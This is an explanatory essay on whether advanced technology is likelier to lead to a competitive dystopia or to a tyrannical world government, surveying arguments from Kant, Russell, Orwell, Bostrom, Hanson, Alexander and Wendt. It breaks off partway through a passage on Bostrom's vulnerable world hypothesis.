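# Competitive dystopia or tyrannical world government: which is the likelier long-run outcome of advanced technology?

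## The two outcomes and how the question arose

People who write about the very long run fear two bad outcomes for civilisation besides its destruction. A competitive dystopia is a lasting world of many rival powers in which competition has removed most of what people value. A tyrannical world government is a single authority that rules all of civilisation against the interests of most people, who cannot remove it. The usual remedy for the first is more central power, and for the second less, so anyone choosing between these remedies has reason to ask which outcome is likelier. Technology affects the answer because weapons, surveillance and artificial intelligence change what rivals can do to one another and what rulers can do to their subjects.

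### Two separate questions

The two outcomes differ in how many powers stand at the top. Life could be good or bad for people living under either one power or several.

| | Good for most people | Bad for most people |
|---|---|---|
| **Many powers at the top** | A league of free republics that keeps the peace | Competitive dystopia, such as a race to settle space that only the fastest-copying settlers survive |
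| **One power at the top** | A democratic world republic | A world dictatorship that nobody can remove |

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a league of republics in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), in which states would end war among themselves while each kept its own laws. Competition inside such a world can be harmless or useful. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the examples of businesses competing for customers and politicians competing for votes, under rules that somebody set up for a purpose.

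Assadi's paper also describes the race for space, an idea it takes from the economist Robin Hanson. Settlers who spend resources on anything other than copying themselves and claiming more territory gradually lose ground to settlers who do nothing else. In the end the universe belongs to beings whose main goal is to reproduce. Assadi admits that such scenarios are highly speculative. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for the wider class of futures that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future is not necessarily bad. Allan Dafoe's term for the bad case is "value erosion", in which competitive pressure permanently destroys much of the future's potential value.

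Placing an outcome in the good column also requires a standard. *Singleton*, a forum post weighing the risks and benefits of a single world government, sets a deliberately modest one, under which such a regime is acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today. Many people would want more from the future, but the modest standard lets us estimate how likely tyranny is without settling disputes about utopia.

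The table does not include extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang". A "whimper" is a civilisation that survives and advances but evolves until the things we value have all but disappeared, which is close to a competitive dystopia. A lasting world tyranny would be a "crunch" if it permanently stopped human development, or a "shriek" if development continued but only within a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. The classification depends heavily on duration. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

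Competition can also cause extinction, for example through nuclear war. Assadi treats extinction separately and defines an evolutionary future as what uncontrolled competition would produce if no extinction came first. The probabilities of the two bad outcomes therefore need not add up to one, and someone could think world tyranny twice as likely as competitive dystopia and still expect neither.

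### Singletons and world governments

A world government in the ordinary sense is a state without rivals. Assadi adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state and describes a world government as a body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force throughout human civilisation, including any settlements in space.

Much of the later literature uses a more abstract idea, the "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

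A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship could both meet this definition, and so could things that nobody would call a government. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and that people hardly notice from day to day. Another is a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another and lets them check who complies. Once enough people have adopted such a code, outsiders do better by joining, so it spreads until everyone follows it. If it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, the code and its followers together are a singleton even though no one holds office.

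In another respect the term is narrower. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, and a world government that a rebellion could topple would lack the first of the two powers. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom said they could be good, bad or neutral, and he thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one.

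### Collective action problems

The coordination problems in question are mostly collective action problems: situations in which each party gains by an act whose costs fall partly on everyone, so that all end up worse off. An arms race is the usual example. Take two states, A and B, that each start with 10 units of welfare. Arming brings a state 3 units, after its costs, in bargaining power over its rival, and it costs the rival 5 units in lost security. (The numbers are imaginary; only their order matters.)

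| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 13 |
| **A arms** | A 13, B 5 | A 8, B 8 |

If B holds back, A gets 13 by arming and 10 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 8 by arming and 5 by holding back. A does better by arming in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both arm and get 8 when they could have had 10. This can happen even if neither government is aggressive or stupid and both know exactly how the race will end. Bostrom noted that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union took place even though people had predicted it.

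An authority that can take 4 units from any state that arms would change these choices. Arming alone would yield 9 instead of 13, less than the 10 from mutual restraint. Arming against an armed rival would yield 4 instead of 8, less than the 5 from holding back. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the other side does. A world government could impose this penalty, which is why it appeals to people who fear competition. A treaty would work as well if both sides could detect and punish cheating. But an authority strong enough to fine any state for arming could also fine it for other reasons.

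Kant outlined this argument. He wrote that standing armies incite states to outdo one another in numbers of armed men, without limit. Eventually peace costs more than a short war would, and the armies themselves become a cause of attack because states go to war to end the expense.

### Lock-in

A regime, a set of values or a pattern of competition, good or bad, is locked in when it has become practically impossible to reverse. Past societies changed partly because rulers died and their successors disagreed with them. Assadi points to ways technology could remove that source of change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work as well as people or more cheaply. A civilisation that left its main decisions and law enforcement to AGI systems could keep its values for as long as the systems kept their goals. Such systems need not age, and they could be copied,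 or reset to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Very long human lifespans would have a similar effect by keeping the same leaders in place. Competition could also lock in an outcome if technology eventually stops advancing, because whichever practices win at that final level may go on winning indefinitely with no new invention to upset them.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend. It directly affects how many powers there will be. When defence is easy, a weak state can hold out against a much richer one. Assadi's example is North Korea, which has an economy about a twentieth the size of South Korea's but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. When attack is easy, a modest advantage may be enough for conquest. If only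 one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without becoming any richer. Strong defence also relieves competitive pressure, since a community that nobody can conquer can keep customs that make it less powerful.

### From Kant to Bostrom

Kant believed that reason points towards a world republic. He argued that states without a common law are like people without one, and that they ought to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations that would finally include all of them. But he wrote that states reject in practice what is correct in theory, so the best one can hope for is an alliance that averts war but is always in danger of breaking down. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) examines a passage in which he also warned that laws lose their vigour as a government's range expands, and that fusing states under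 one overgrown power leads to "a soulless despotism".

Scholars disagree about what Kant meant. Pauline Kleingeld holds that he objected only to creating a world state by violence, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. Fang replies that on Kant's own account most states began in violence, and that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now. On Fang's reading, a ruler with no foreign rivals has no pressing reason to leave subjects the freedom on which commerce and enlightenment depend, and the affairs of a world state are too remote to hold ordinary people's interest. This reading fits Kant's wording better, because he says that the condition of universal peace may itself be more dangerous to freedom. However, Kant expected the despotism to decay into anarchy, so anyone who now argues that a world tyranny could be permanent has to explain why it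 would not decay in this way.

The atomic bomb made the choice look urgent. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, had already feared that science would serve the power of dominant groups more than human happiness. Russell (1945) began writing *The Atomic Bomb* three days after the destruction of Hiroshima. He expected both sides in the next war to lose every large city, laboratory and seat of government, leaving small farming communities like those of the Dark Ages. He proposed an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium and enough troops to guard both.

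He thought this Utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to it. As a second best, he suggested that America use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on other countries, with one or two short wars if necessary. Failing that, he hoped that a single power would come out of the next world war strong enough to keep the peace everywhere. In the article he did not discuss how people might restrain such an authority once it had become, in his word, "irresistible".

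Critics later accused Russell of wanting to drop the bomb on Russia. According to *Russell and Preventive War*, they overlooked that his policy was a conditional threat, though Russell said in 1959 that he had been prepared to go to war if the Soviets had not given in. In his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind", quoted in The Japan Times (2016), he reduced the future to three possibilities: the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or one government for the whole world. He predicted that one of them would come about before the century ended, but none did, as UnHerd pointed out in 2021.

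Five years earlier, in October 1945, George Orwell had described the possibility missing from Russell's list. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, he asked how hard the new weapon was to make. He argued that expensive weapons such as tanks, battleships and bombers favour despotism, while cheap ones such as muskets, rifles and hand-grenades give ordinary people a chance. Since only three or four countries could afford the bomb, he expected two or three super-states, each ruled by a self-elected oligarchy, to divide the world and tacitly agree never to use the bomb on one another. Unable to conquer their rivals and safe from revolt at home, they might last as long as the slave empires of antiquity, in a permanent state of "cold war". According to OUPblog, Orwell seems to have been the first to apply that phrase to the post-war world.

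Orwell was right that nuclear powers could avoid all-out war with one another without a common government. He was wrong, at least as a general rule, that they would be oligarchies, since several are democracies. His forecast also fits badly with either of the two standard fears. It has many powers rather than one world government, and these super-states are tyrannical because they are secure enough to treat their subjects as they please, not because they compete with one another. A world of many powers can therefore be bad without being a competitive dystopia in the strict sense.

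In his papers of the 2000s, Bostrom extended the question from the next few decades to the whole future of intelligent life and considered both dangers together. A singleton could prevent arms races and steer a population away from evolutionary paths that end in dystopia. But if it went bad, the whole civilisation would too, and there would be no healthier state left to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people something better. This is Kant's worry about a state without rivals, with the added danger that surveillance and mind control might make the singleton permanent.

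### What "likelier in the long run" can mean

The claim that one outcome is likelier than the other can mean at least three things: that it will come first, that it would last once it arrived, or that it will fill more of the future, counting all the time civilisation has left and perhaps all the space it will occupy.

An outcome can come first and last a very long time, yet fill only a small part of the future. Suppose that a world tyranny is certain to arise within two centuries, lasts a million years and then breaks up into competing states that never reunite. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the tyranny fills a thousandth of that time and competition fills almost all the rest. Assadi makes this point about world governments in general, including good ones. He also reports a remark by the researcher Lukas Finnveden that even a united planet faces the problem of competition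 again whenever its civilisation meets one from another planet.

Which outcome comes first can still matter a great deal. A tyranny that locks itself in settles all three questions. If competition comes first, it may change what people want. A world government that later ended the competition, even a well-meaning one, would then choose the future according to values the competition had already shaped.

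## The view that unrestrained competition is the default

Some of the largest changes in human life happened without anyone choosing them. Rival groups adopted whatever helped them win, and other groups copied them or disappeared. People who regard competition as the default expect this to continue unless a deliberate and lasting arrangement stops it.

### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical example is the replacement of hunting and gathering by farming. Farming yields more food per acre than foraging, so farming societies could support larger populations. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years of such conflicts, nearly everyone lived by farming.

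Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. But a way of life can spread even if it makes individuals worse off, because conquest depends on a group's total strength, not on how well each member eats. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, and that poor health makes each farmer half as good a fighter as a forager. The farmers still have the strength of 500 foragers, so they take the valley. A band of foragers that foresaw this could not have saved itself by refusing to farm, because it would have stayed small.

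The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that humanity never chose agriculture, so it was not really a mistake. People in the Stone Age could not consult one another across continents or enforce a common decision. If they had been able to choose, Assadi thinks most of them would probably not have destroyed the foraging way of life.

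Assadi offers this account as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, and parts of it are open to doubt. Some foragers may have been glad to start farming, since the extra food was a gain until population growth used it up. But families who planted fields to get through the winter were not deciding how everyone would live 5,000 years later, so the example holds even if each step was voluntary.

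### Three ways to stop competition

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give adopters an advantage but have bad long-run effects. Several independent powers could also enforce such a ban on one another through strong multilateral coordination. The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, would make a ban unnecessary. Foragers on remote islands had this advantage until farmers learned to cross oceans.

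If none of these conditions holds, a power that gives up an advantageous practice loses ground to the powers that keep it, until it either resumes the practice or ceases to matter. Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could then prevent an evolutionary future. Anyone who dismisses the possibility must therefore be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold. He does not argue for a particular probability, but he gives a formula for calculating a minimum.

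Meeting one of the conditions would make it possible to choose the future but would not guarantee that anyone does. A world government might let the competition continue. If it wanted to intervene, it would need to know a great deal about the distant effects of its decisions, and Assadi leaves open whether anyone could know that much. The condition would also have to last.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that nothing else could stop competition from deciding the future. Competitive pressure might be too weak or too erratic to push the world in any particular direction, which seems to be roughly the case today. Rich countries spend heavily on things that give them no obvious advantage over their rivals, yet they survive. The argument therefore works only if there is reason to expect stronger pressure in future.

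### Why the present may be an exception

Hanson calls the present a "dream time", in which people are rich enough to act on beliefs and tastes that do little to help them survive. In a 2025 interview, The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*, he also describes today's interconnected world culture as a historical anomaly. He and Assadi give two main reasons to think the freedom of this period may end.

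Most people now live well above subsistence, the income at which they can just survive and replace themselves. Income per person can keep rising only while output grows faster than population. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, this must eventually stop, and population growth might then push incomes back down. "This Is the Dream Time" (Hanson, 2009) shows that any such limit would be reached soon on a cosmic timescale. If income doubled only once a century, after a million years it would have grown by a factor of about 1 followed by 3,000 zeros, while our galaxy has only about 1 followed by 70 zeros atoms. People struggling to survive cannot keep many customs that leave them with less food or safety.

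Population growth is the doubtful part of this argument, since birth rates have fallen sharply in rich countries. But the population could still grow in the long run if some groups go on having large families. A group that makes up one person in a thousand and grows by 1 per cent a year would be as large as the rest of the population in about 700 years, if the rest stayed the same size. This assumes that the group's children keep its customs, and in practice many leave.

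The assumption would be safer for digital minds. Hanson has long studied the prospect of emulations, computer copies of human brains that can do the same jobs as people. On the Jim Rutt Show, he said that factories could make emulations quickly, and that their numbers would drive wages down to near subsistence. He added that wages have been near that level for most of human history. A copy would also start with the outlook of its original, so it would be less likely to abandon that outlook than a child is to abandon its parents' customs.

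The second reason is that technology may change too fast for selection to work. Suppose that groups with a certain custom grow 1 per cent faster in each generation than groups without it. The custom would take more than 900 generations to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. If new technology changes which customs are useful every generation or two, none of them has time to take over. Assadi cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a criticism only because wars change. If technological change slowed or stopped, selection would have time to act.

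Hanson also argues more generally that the further ahead we look, the more competition matters. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he distinguishes what we want from what we must accommodate. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours does not have to work or even eat, and can spend the day making art. Someone planning for the next ten years has to compete with other people for jobs. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will almost certainly survive the year, but it is less likely to make a profit for decades. The argument applies only to disadvantages that persist, not to a firm whose costs are higher than its rivals' one year and lower the next.

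A commenter on the post objected that states compete as well as individuals, and that a state that kept its population down would have a surplus to spend on power. It could then defeat states whose people had multiplied until they were poor. The commenter thought this does not happen now because the great powers have suppressed wars of expansion since 1945, which allows badly run states to survive. The objection may be right about living standards. But competition would still be shaping the future, because a state's population policy would survive by making the state strong, whether or not people liked it.

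Another reader argued that we should plan for worlds in which competition is mild, because fierce competition would lead to the same equilibrium whatever we do now. That may be good advice about where to spend effort, but it isn't evidence about which kind of world is more likely.

### Minds shaped by work

Competition could change minds as well as customs. Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes two ways a civilisation might keep growing more complex and productive while losing what people care about. In both, minds run as software and can copy and edit themselves, so changes that would take biological evolution thousands of generations could happen quickly.

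In the first scenario, minds lose their leisure. Humour, love, games, music and conversation either helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce or came along with traits that did. Nothing guarantees that they will stay useful. Two versions of a software accountant might do equally good work and cost the same to run, but one works twelve hours a day while the other works ten and spends two on music. The first would produce a fifth more, so it could pay for a fifth more copies. After 40 rounds of copying at these rates, it would outnumber the musical version by almost 1,500 to one, even if neither version disliked music.

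Some pastimes, such as writing good poetry or giving lavish parties, might survive because they show that a person has talent or wealth to spare. Bostrom doubted that this would preserve such pastimes for long, because software minds might prove their abilities more easily, for instance by letting others test copies of them or inspect their code.

In the second scenario, minds lose consciousness. A software mind might find it cheaper to buy a standard module for a mental task than to do the task itself. If it kept replacing parts of itself this way, it could become a collection of modules that did excellent work but was no longer conscious. A whole economy of such collections could produce great technological achievements with nobody to enjoy them. Assadi calls this a particularly extreme case and compares the loss of unneeded mental traits to the loss of feet in whales.

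The scenario depends on whether intelligent work requires consciousness, which nobody knows. If it does, competition would preserve consciousness, since minds without it would do worse work. Leisure would be lost either way if it takes more from output than it adds and better workers become more numerous.

Bostrom presented both scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. He thought that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a singleton, because individuals who refused to change would just fall behind. The singleton would alter which kinds of minds prospered, for example by taxing those that had given up everything except work and subsidising the others.

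In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warned readers not to assume that an emulation would be unhappy working constantly just because they would be. Competition could favour workers who love their jobs or workers who are terrified of failing, depending on which get more done.

### The race for space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, makes the argument about selection more exact with a model of space settlement. In the model, colonists spread between "oases", such as stars, in vessels he calls seeds. A colony grows by using the resources of its oasis and then launches seeds of its own. Many fail on the way because they break down or hit dust or cosmic rays. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first.

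The colonists choose which oases to settle, how long to stay before launching, how far and how fast their seeds fly, and what resources to put into making each seed hardier. These choices involve trade-offs. For example, a longer stay gives a colony the resources to launch more seeds but delays the next generation.

Slightly simplified, the number of new colonies that a colony can expect to found at the edge of settled space is

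G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources available for making seeds, which rises with the length of the stay. C is the amount of resources needed to make each seed. A is the number of seeds that a colony must launch for one to survive, which rises with the distance. The distance from one colony to the next is x, and the time from one landing to the next is T. Under Hanson's selection rule, the colonists at the front will be those who maximize their average speed, x/T, while keeping G at 1 or more.

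If the leading colonists have a G of 3, some of their descendants could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still more than replace themselves. These descendants would pull ahead of the old leaders. This could repeat until G fell to 1. At the front, then, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives on average to found another.

The following example compares two kinds of settlers, again with imaginary numbers.

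| | Patient settlers | Hasty settlers |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay before launching** | 1,000 years | 200 years |
| **Flight of 100 light-years at half the speed of light** | 200 years | 200 years |
| **Seeds launched by each colony** | 1,000 | 10 |
| **New colonies, if one seed in ten survives** | 100 | 1 |
| **Distance covered in 12,000 years** | 1,000 light-years | 3,000 light-years |

The patient settlers multiply a hundredfold in each generation, while the hasty ones at the front only replace themselves. But the hasty settlers reach every distant oasis first. Some of them fall behind the front by accident, and in Hanson's model their descendants grow more numerous with each generation. By the time the patient settlers arrive, hasty settlers have taken most of the good oases.

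If colonists differ in what they value, pass their values on, and are free to act on them, the front comes to consist of colonists who value whatever keeps them there. This can happen even if none of the original colonists valued speed above everything else.

The model also predicts that hardy seeds would be extremely valuable. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk at every point along the way lets one in a million survive, so a million hardier seeds would yield as many survivors as a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists who followed the strategies that selection favours would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had begun to slow, because until then they would gain more by staying and growing.

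Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the front. Colonists there who kept their ancestors' values would hurry to catch up with it rather than stay to build stable, long-lasting civilisations. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Resources that could not support rapid growth, perhaps including most starlight, would go unused. This would leave a largely empty region with a few untouched oases, and Hanson suggested that our solar system might be one.

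The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions that technology does not change and that colonies neither coordinate nor recognise claims to empty oases. Hanson admitted that he had thought little about slower waves of colonists with different values, who might settle what the first wave left behind. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points to another limit. Selection has a strong effect in Hanson's model because the colonists make many short hops, each of which starts a new generation. The hasty settlers in the table go through 30 generations in 12,000 years. If settlers instead crossed enormous distances in a few jumps, selection would have few generations to act on, and the first colonists' values would matter more.

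Hanson's later work puts more weight on coordination. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) wrote that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe. Hanson (2008) said that whether our descendants plunder space or treat it gently depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. He therefore predicts the wildfire if coordination fails, and he leaves open whether it will.

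### The general pattern

The race for space and the economy of software minds share a structure with many ordinary problems. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) collected examples and named the pattern after Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Allen Ginsberg had used the name in his poem *Howl* for the destructive forces of modern society. Alexander used it for systems that nobody controls and that everyone inside them hates.

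Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* counts fourteen scenarios in the essay, including arms races and overcrowded islands. One of the clearest is about a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. If all of them pollute, each loses the full $1,000 and earns nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if all of them use filters, each earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The other owners have the same incentive, and if they all switch their filters off, they earn nothing again.

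Modest goodwill would solve the problem if the owners stayed the same. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total, so he would leave it on if he valued a dollar of theirs at even 30 cents of his own. But if owners can use their profits to buy more farms, those who pollute will expand faster than those who do not, until most farms belong to people without much goodwill, unless the kinder owners can exclude or punish the polluters.

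Alexander generalised from such cases. When competitors all strive for one thing, some find that they can get more of it by sacrificing something else of value. They prosper, and those who refuse die out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage any more, but all are worse off than before. Competitors then look for something else to sacrifice.

He named four things that have kept this process from running to its end. There may be resources to spare. Competition has physical limits, since an employer gains nothing by working people until they collapse. Competitors often have to please someone, such as customers or voters, and people sometimes coordinate.

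Alexander feared that technology would weaken the first three. Population growth can use up spare resources, a software worker does not need sleep, and a business whose customers are machines does not need to please people. This would leave only coordination, and he concluded that humanity's best hope was a superintelligence that shared human values and was powerful enough to keep competition in check everywhere. Such a superintelligence would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

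The essay offers analogies rather than a model like Hanson's, so it cannot be used to predict how fast values would disappear or which would go first. Many of its traps are less worrying within a country, where a government can fine the owners who pollute, but no government has authority over the great powers.

### Uncompetitive practices that survive

Modern life seems to include many practices that competition should have eliminated. Assadi cites civilian nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. A country that relaxed its restrictions could apparently have more energy and less illness from pollution. Constitutions and religions also preserve decisions made long ago. In 1787, John Adams predicted that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and many of them are still in place.

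Some of these practices may be more useful than they look. A religion that forbids work on one day a week gives up some output, but it may gain more from trust among its members or from larger families. But if we explained every practice this way, we would be calling practices competitive simply because they had survived.

The size of the disadvantage is a better explanation. A rule that makes a country's economy 0.1 per cent smaller will not get the country conquered, and the arithmetic of selection suggests that competition could take thousands of generations to eliminate a practice with such a small handicap. Several practices may also be equally good at keeping a society strong, in which case history or taste decides between them. Competition can therefore rule out some futures without determining every detail of the one that happens.

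Assadi accepts that choice and imitation may matter more than selection at present. He argues that this is weak evidence about the long run if it is caused by unusual wealth and rapid change. A few centuries are indeed a small sample from which to predict the next million years. But his argument assumes that incomes will fall back towards subsistence and that technology will slow down, and neither has happened so far.

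This view also allows for a different outcome. If the present is a rare period in which societies can safely ignore competition, they could use it to set up a world government or some other arrangement that would keep competition from returning.

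## The view that a world government is likelier, and likely to be tyrannical

This view combines the claim that a world government will form with the claim that it will be a tyranny. Many writers accept one without the other. The probability of a tyrannical world government is the chance that a world government forms multiplied by the chance that it would be tyrannical if it did. Someone who puts these at 60 per cent and 50 per cent should therefore put the combination at 30 per cent, which could still be higher than the chance of a competitive dystopia.

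The chance that a world government forms is connected to the chance that it is tyrannical, because a government's character depends partly on how it came about. States that join a federation, unlike conquered states, can set conditions.

### Reasons to expect a single authority

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that a singleton will eventually form. He thought this more likely true than not, and gave several reasons but no calculation. People have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances, and he thought this trend pointed towards a single unit. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence might make the whole world easier to govern. One group might get so far ahead in AI, or in building machines atom by atom, that it could stop everyone else from catching up.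 Support for a singleton might also grow gradually if problems that only a singleton could solve became more pressing.

Bostrom also mentioned forces that could work against a singleton. Cryptography could make some kinds of central control harder, and people who thought a singleton was too dangerous could resist it.

He also wrote that a singleton could form without anybody seizing or granting power, if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values. Something like this could begin if, as Hanson claims, national elites are merging into one world elite. Officials who belonged to one social circle and cared about its good opinion might adopt the same policies in every country without signing a treaty. But a shared outlook is much weaker than a monopoly of force. Britain, Germany and Russia went to war in 1914 even though their rulers were cousins.

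In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that a world government seems pretty likely eventually, partly because people are so eager to decide their future collectively. He does not expect one soon. Existing forms of government become less competent and less accountable as they get larger, and he thinks a world government built on them would probably not last long. *Dangers of Competent Governance* notes that governments and private organisations have both grown enormously over the last few centuries, perhaps because people have got better at running them. Further improvement could make a world government practical.

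The improvement he has in mind is futarchy, his own invention, in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He worries about a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals while cultural drift slowly led its comfortable population towards extinction. That would be a terrible result, but a government that pleased its residents throughout would not obviously be a tyranny.

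### The struggle for recognition

The political scientist Alexander Wendt makes the boldest prediction. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though he says his theory does not depend on the date. His world state, like Assadi's world government, has a monopoly on legitimate force. To create one, states would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and give a common authority the power to make binding decisions about force.

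Part of the argument is that rival states without a common ruler have to keep up with one another's military technology, so war becomes more destructive over time. Wendt borrows fellow political scientist Daniel Deudney's comparison of states before the nuclear age to billiard balls and states since then to eggs. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that individuals should obey a government because without one anybody could kill them. States that a missile attack could destroy in an afternoon seem to have the same reason to accept a common power.

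Wendt does not think this reason is enough. A nuclear power can deter attack by threatening to retaliate, so its position is less desperate than that of Hobbes's individuals. And even if every state would be safer under a common authority, each may fear giving up its weapons before the authority exists.

Wendt therefore adds a second motive, from the philosopher Hegel. People want recognition as well as safety, meaning that they want others to treat them as persons with rights, whom nobody may kill or use at will. They want the same standing for their groups, and will sometimes die for recognition. An order that denies it to some people must spend resources holding them down. Hegel added that a master gains little from a slave's respect, because he does not respect the slave's opinion. On this account, only mutual and equal recognition is stable in the long run. Wendt describes five stages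 on the way there.

| Stage | Relations between states | Why the stage does not last |
|---|---|---|
| **System of states** | They recognise no rights in one another | Strong states conquer weak ones, and equals wear each other out |
| **Society of states** | They accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars | Wars become costlier, and citizens grow less willing to die in them |
| **World society** | They settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of a state that breaks the peace |
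| **Collective security** | They defend one another | Any member can leave, rearm and attack |
| **World state** | A common authority enforces everyone's rights | Wendt expects this stage to last unless an outside shock destroys it |

The great powers are the main obstacle to a world government, since they have the most to lose by accepting a common law. Wendt argues that holding out would become more dangerous for them than joining, because small states and armed groups will obtain more destructive weapons and some states will combine to form new great powers.

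The theory is hard to test. Wendt accepts that the world may slip back to an earlier stage, and claims only that it will eventually recover. He also treats decolonisation, which created dozens of new states, as progress towards a world state, because peoples need recognition before they can willingly join something larger. That may be true, but it means that either a rise or a fall in the number of states can count as support for the theory. The desire for recognition could also lead people to insist on keeping a state of their own. Shannon and Wendt (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, argued over whether the theory leaves enough room for human agency, and Wendt (2015) was still defending the theory. He has identified a real source of pressure towards unification, but he has not shown that it must overcome deterrence and national loyalty.

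Wendt's theory also counts against the claim that a world government would be a tyranny. A world empire would deny recognition to the people it had conquered, so they would keep struggling for it. He thinks that if the Axis powers had conquered the world, their subjects would eventually have broken up the empire, or the conquerors would have had to accept them as equals.

### A forecast from three schools

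Jebari and Adler (2025) make a similar forecast on broader grounds in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper for the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. They expect the risk of human extinction to fall eventually, because the main schools of thought in international relations all offer reasons to expect unification.

Realists hold that states seek security above all. Most early realists dismissed the idea of a world state, but the atomic bomb changed some minds. In 1947 James Burnham argued that the bomb would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire that controlled all nuclear weapons. Constructivists, including Wendt, emphasise ideas such as honour and recognition. Liberals point to trade, which makes war more expensive and creates a demand for common rules, and to international institutions, which are easier to keep than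 to replace. They also argue that democracies rarely fight one another, and many expect democracy to spread.

Jebari and Adler think that if unification happens at all, it will probably take centuries rather than millennia. One of their reasons is that world imports and exports combined rose from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022.

The schools agree only loosely, because a "world system of governance", in the paper's sense, can be anything from a centralised world state to a voluntary union like the European Union. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) had found the same range of meanings among scholars returning to the subject. A union that its members can leave lacks a monopoly of force. The forecast is therefore stronger evidence for closer cooperation than for a world government, and it provides little evidence about tyranny.

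Many realists also reject the forecast. John Mearsheimer, one of the best known, argues that international institutions serve the interests of powerful states, so other states will not submit to them. He also thinks that oceans prevent any one state from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, space-based systems, long-range drones and cyber attacks all reach further than the British Empire's forces did. That is a fair reply about distance, but they don't explain how a state could conquer a distant country that has nuclear weapons, and they leave Mearsheimer's point about institutions to his liberal critics.

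### Fear as a cause of centralisation

People might also accept a world government out of fear of living without one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put one back once it is drawn.

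His main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, but in this history it requires only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long, because to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. Governments could not have collected all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later, extortionists, nihilists or curious people would have started blowing up cities.

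The vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

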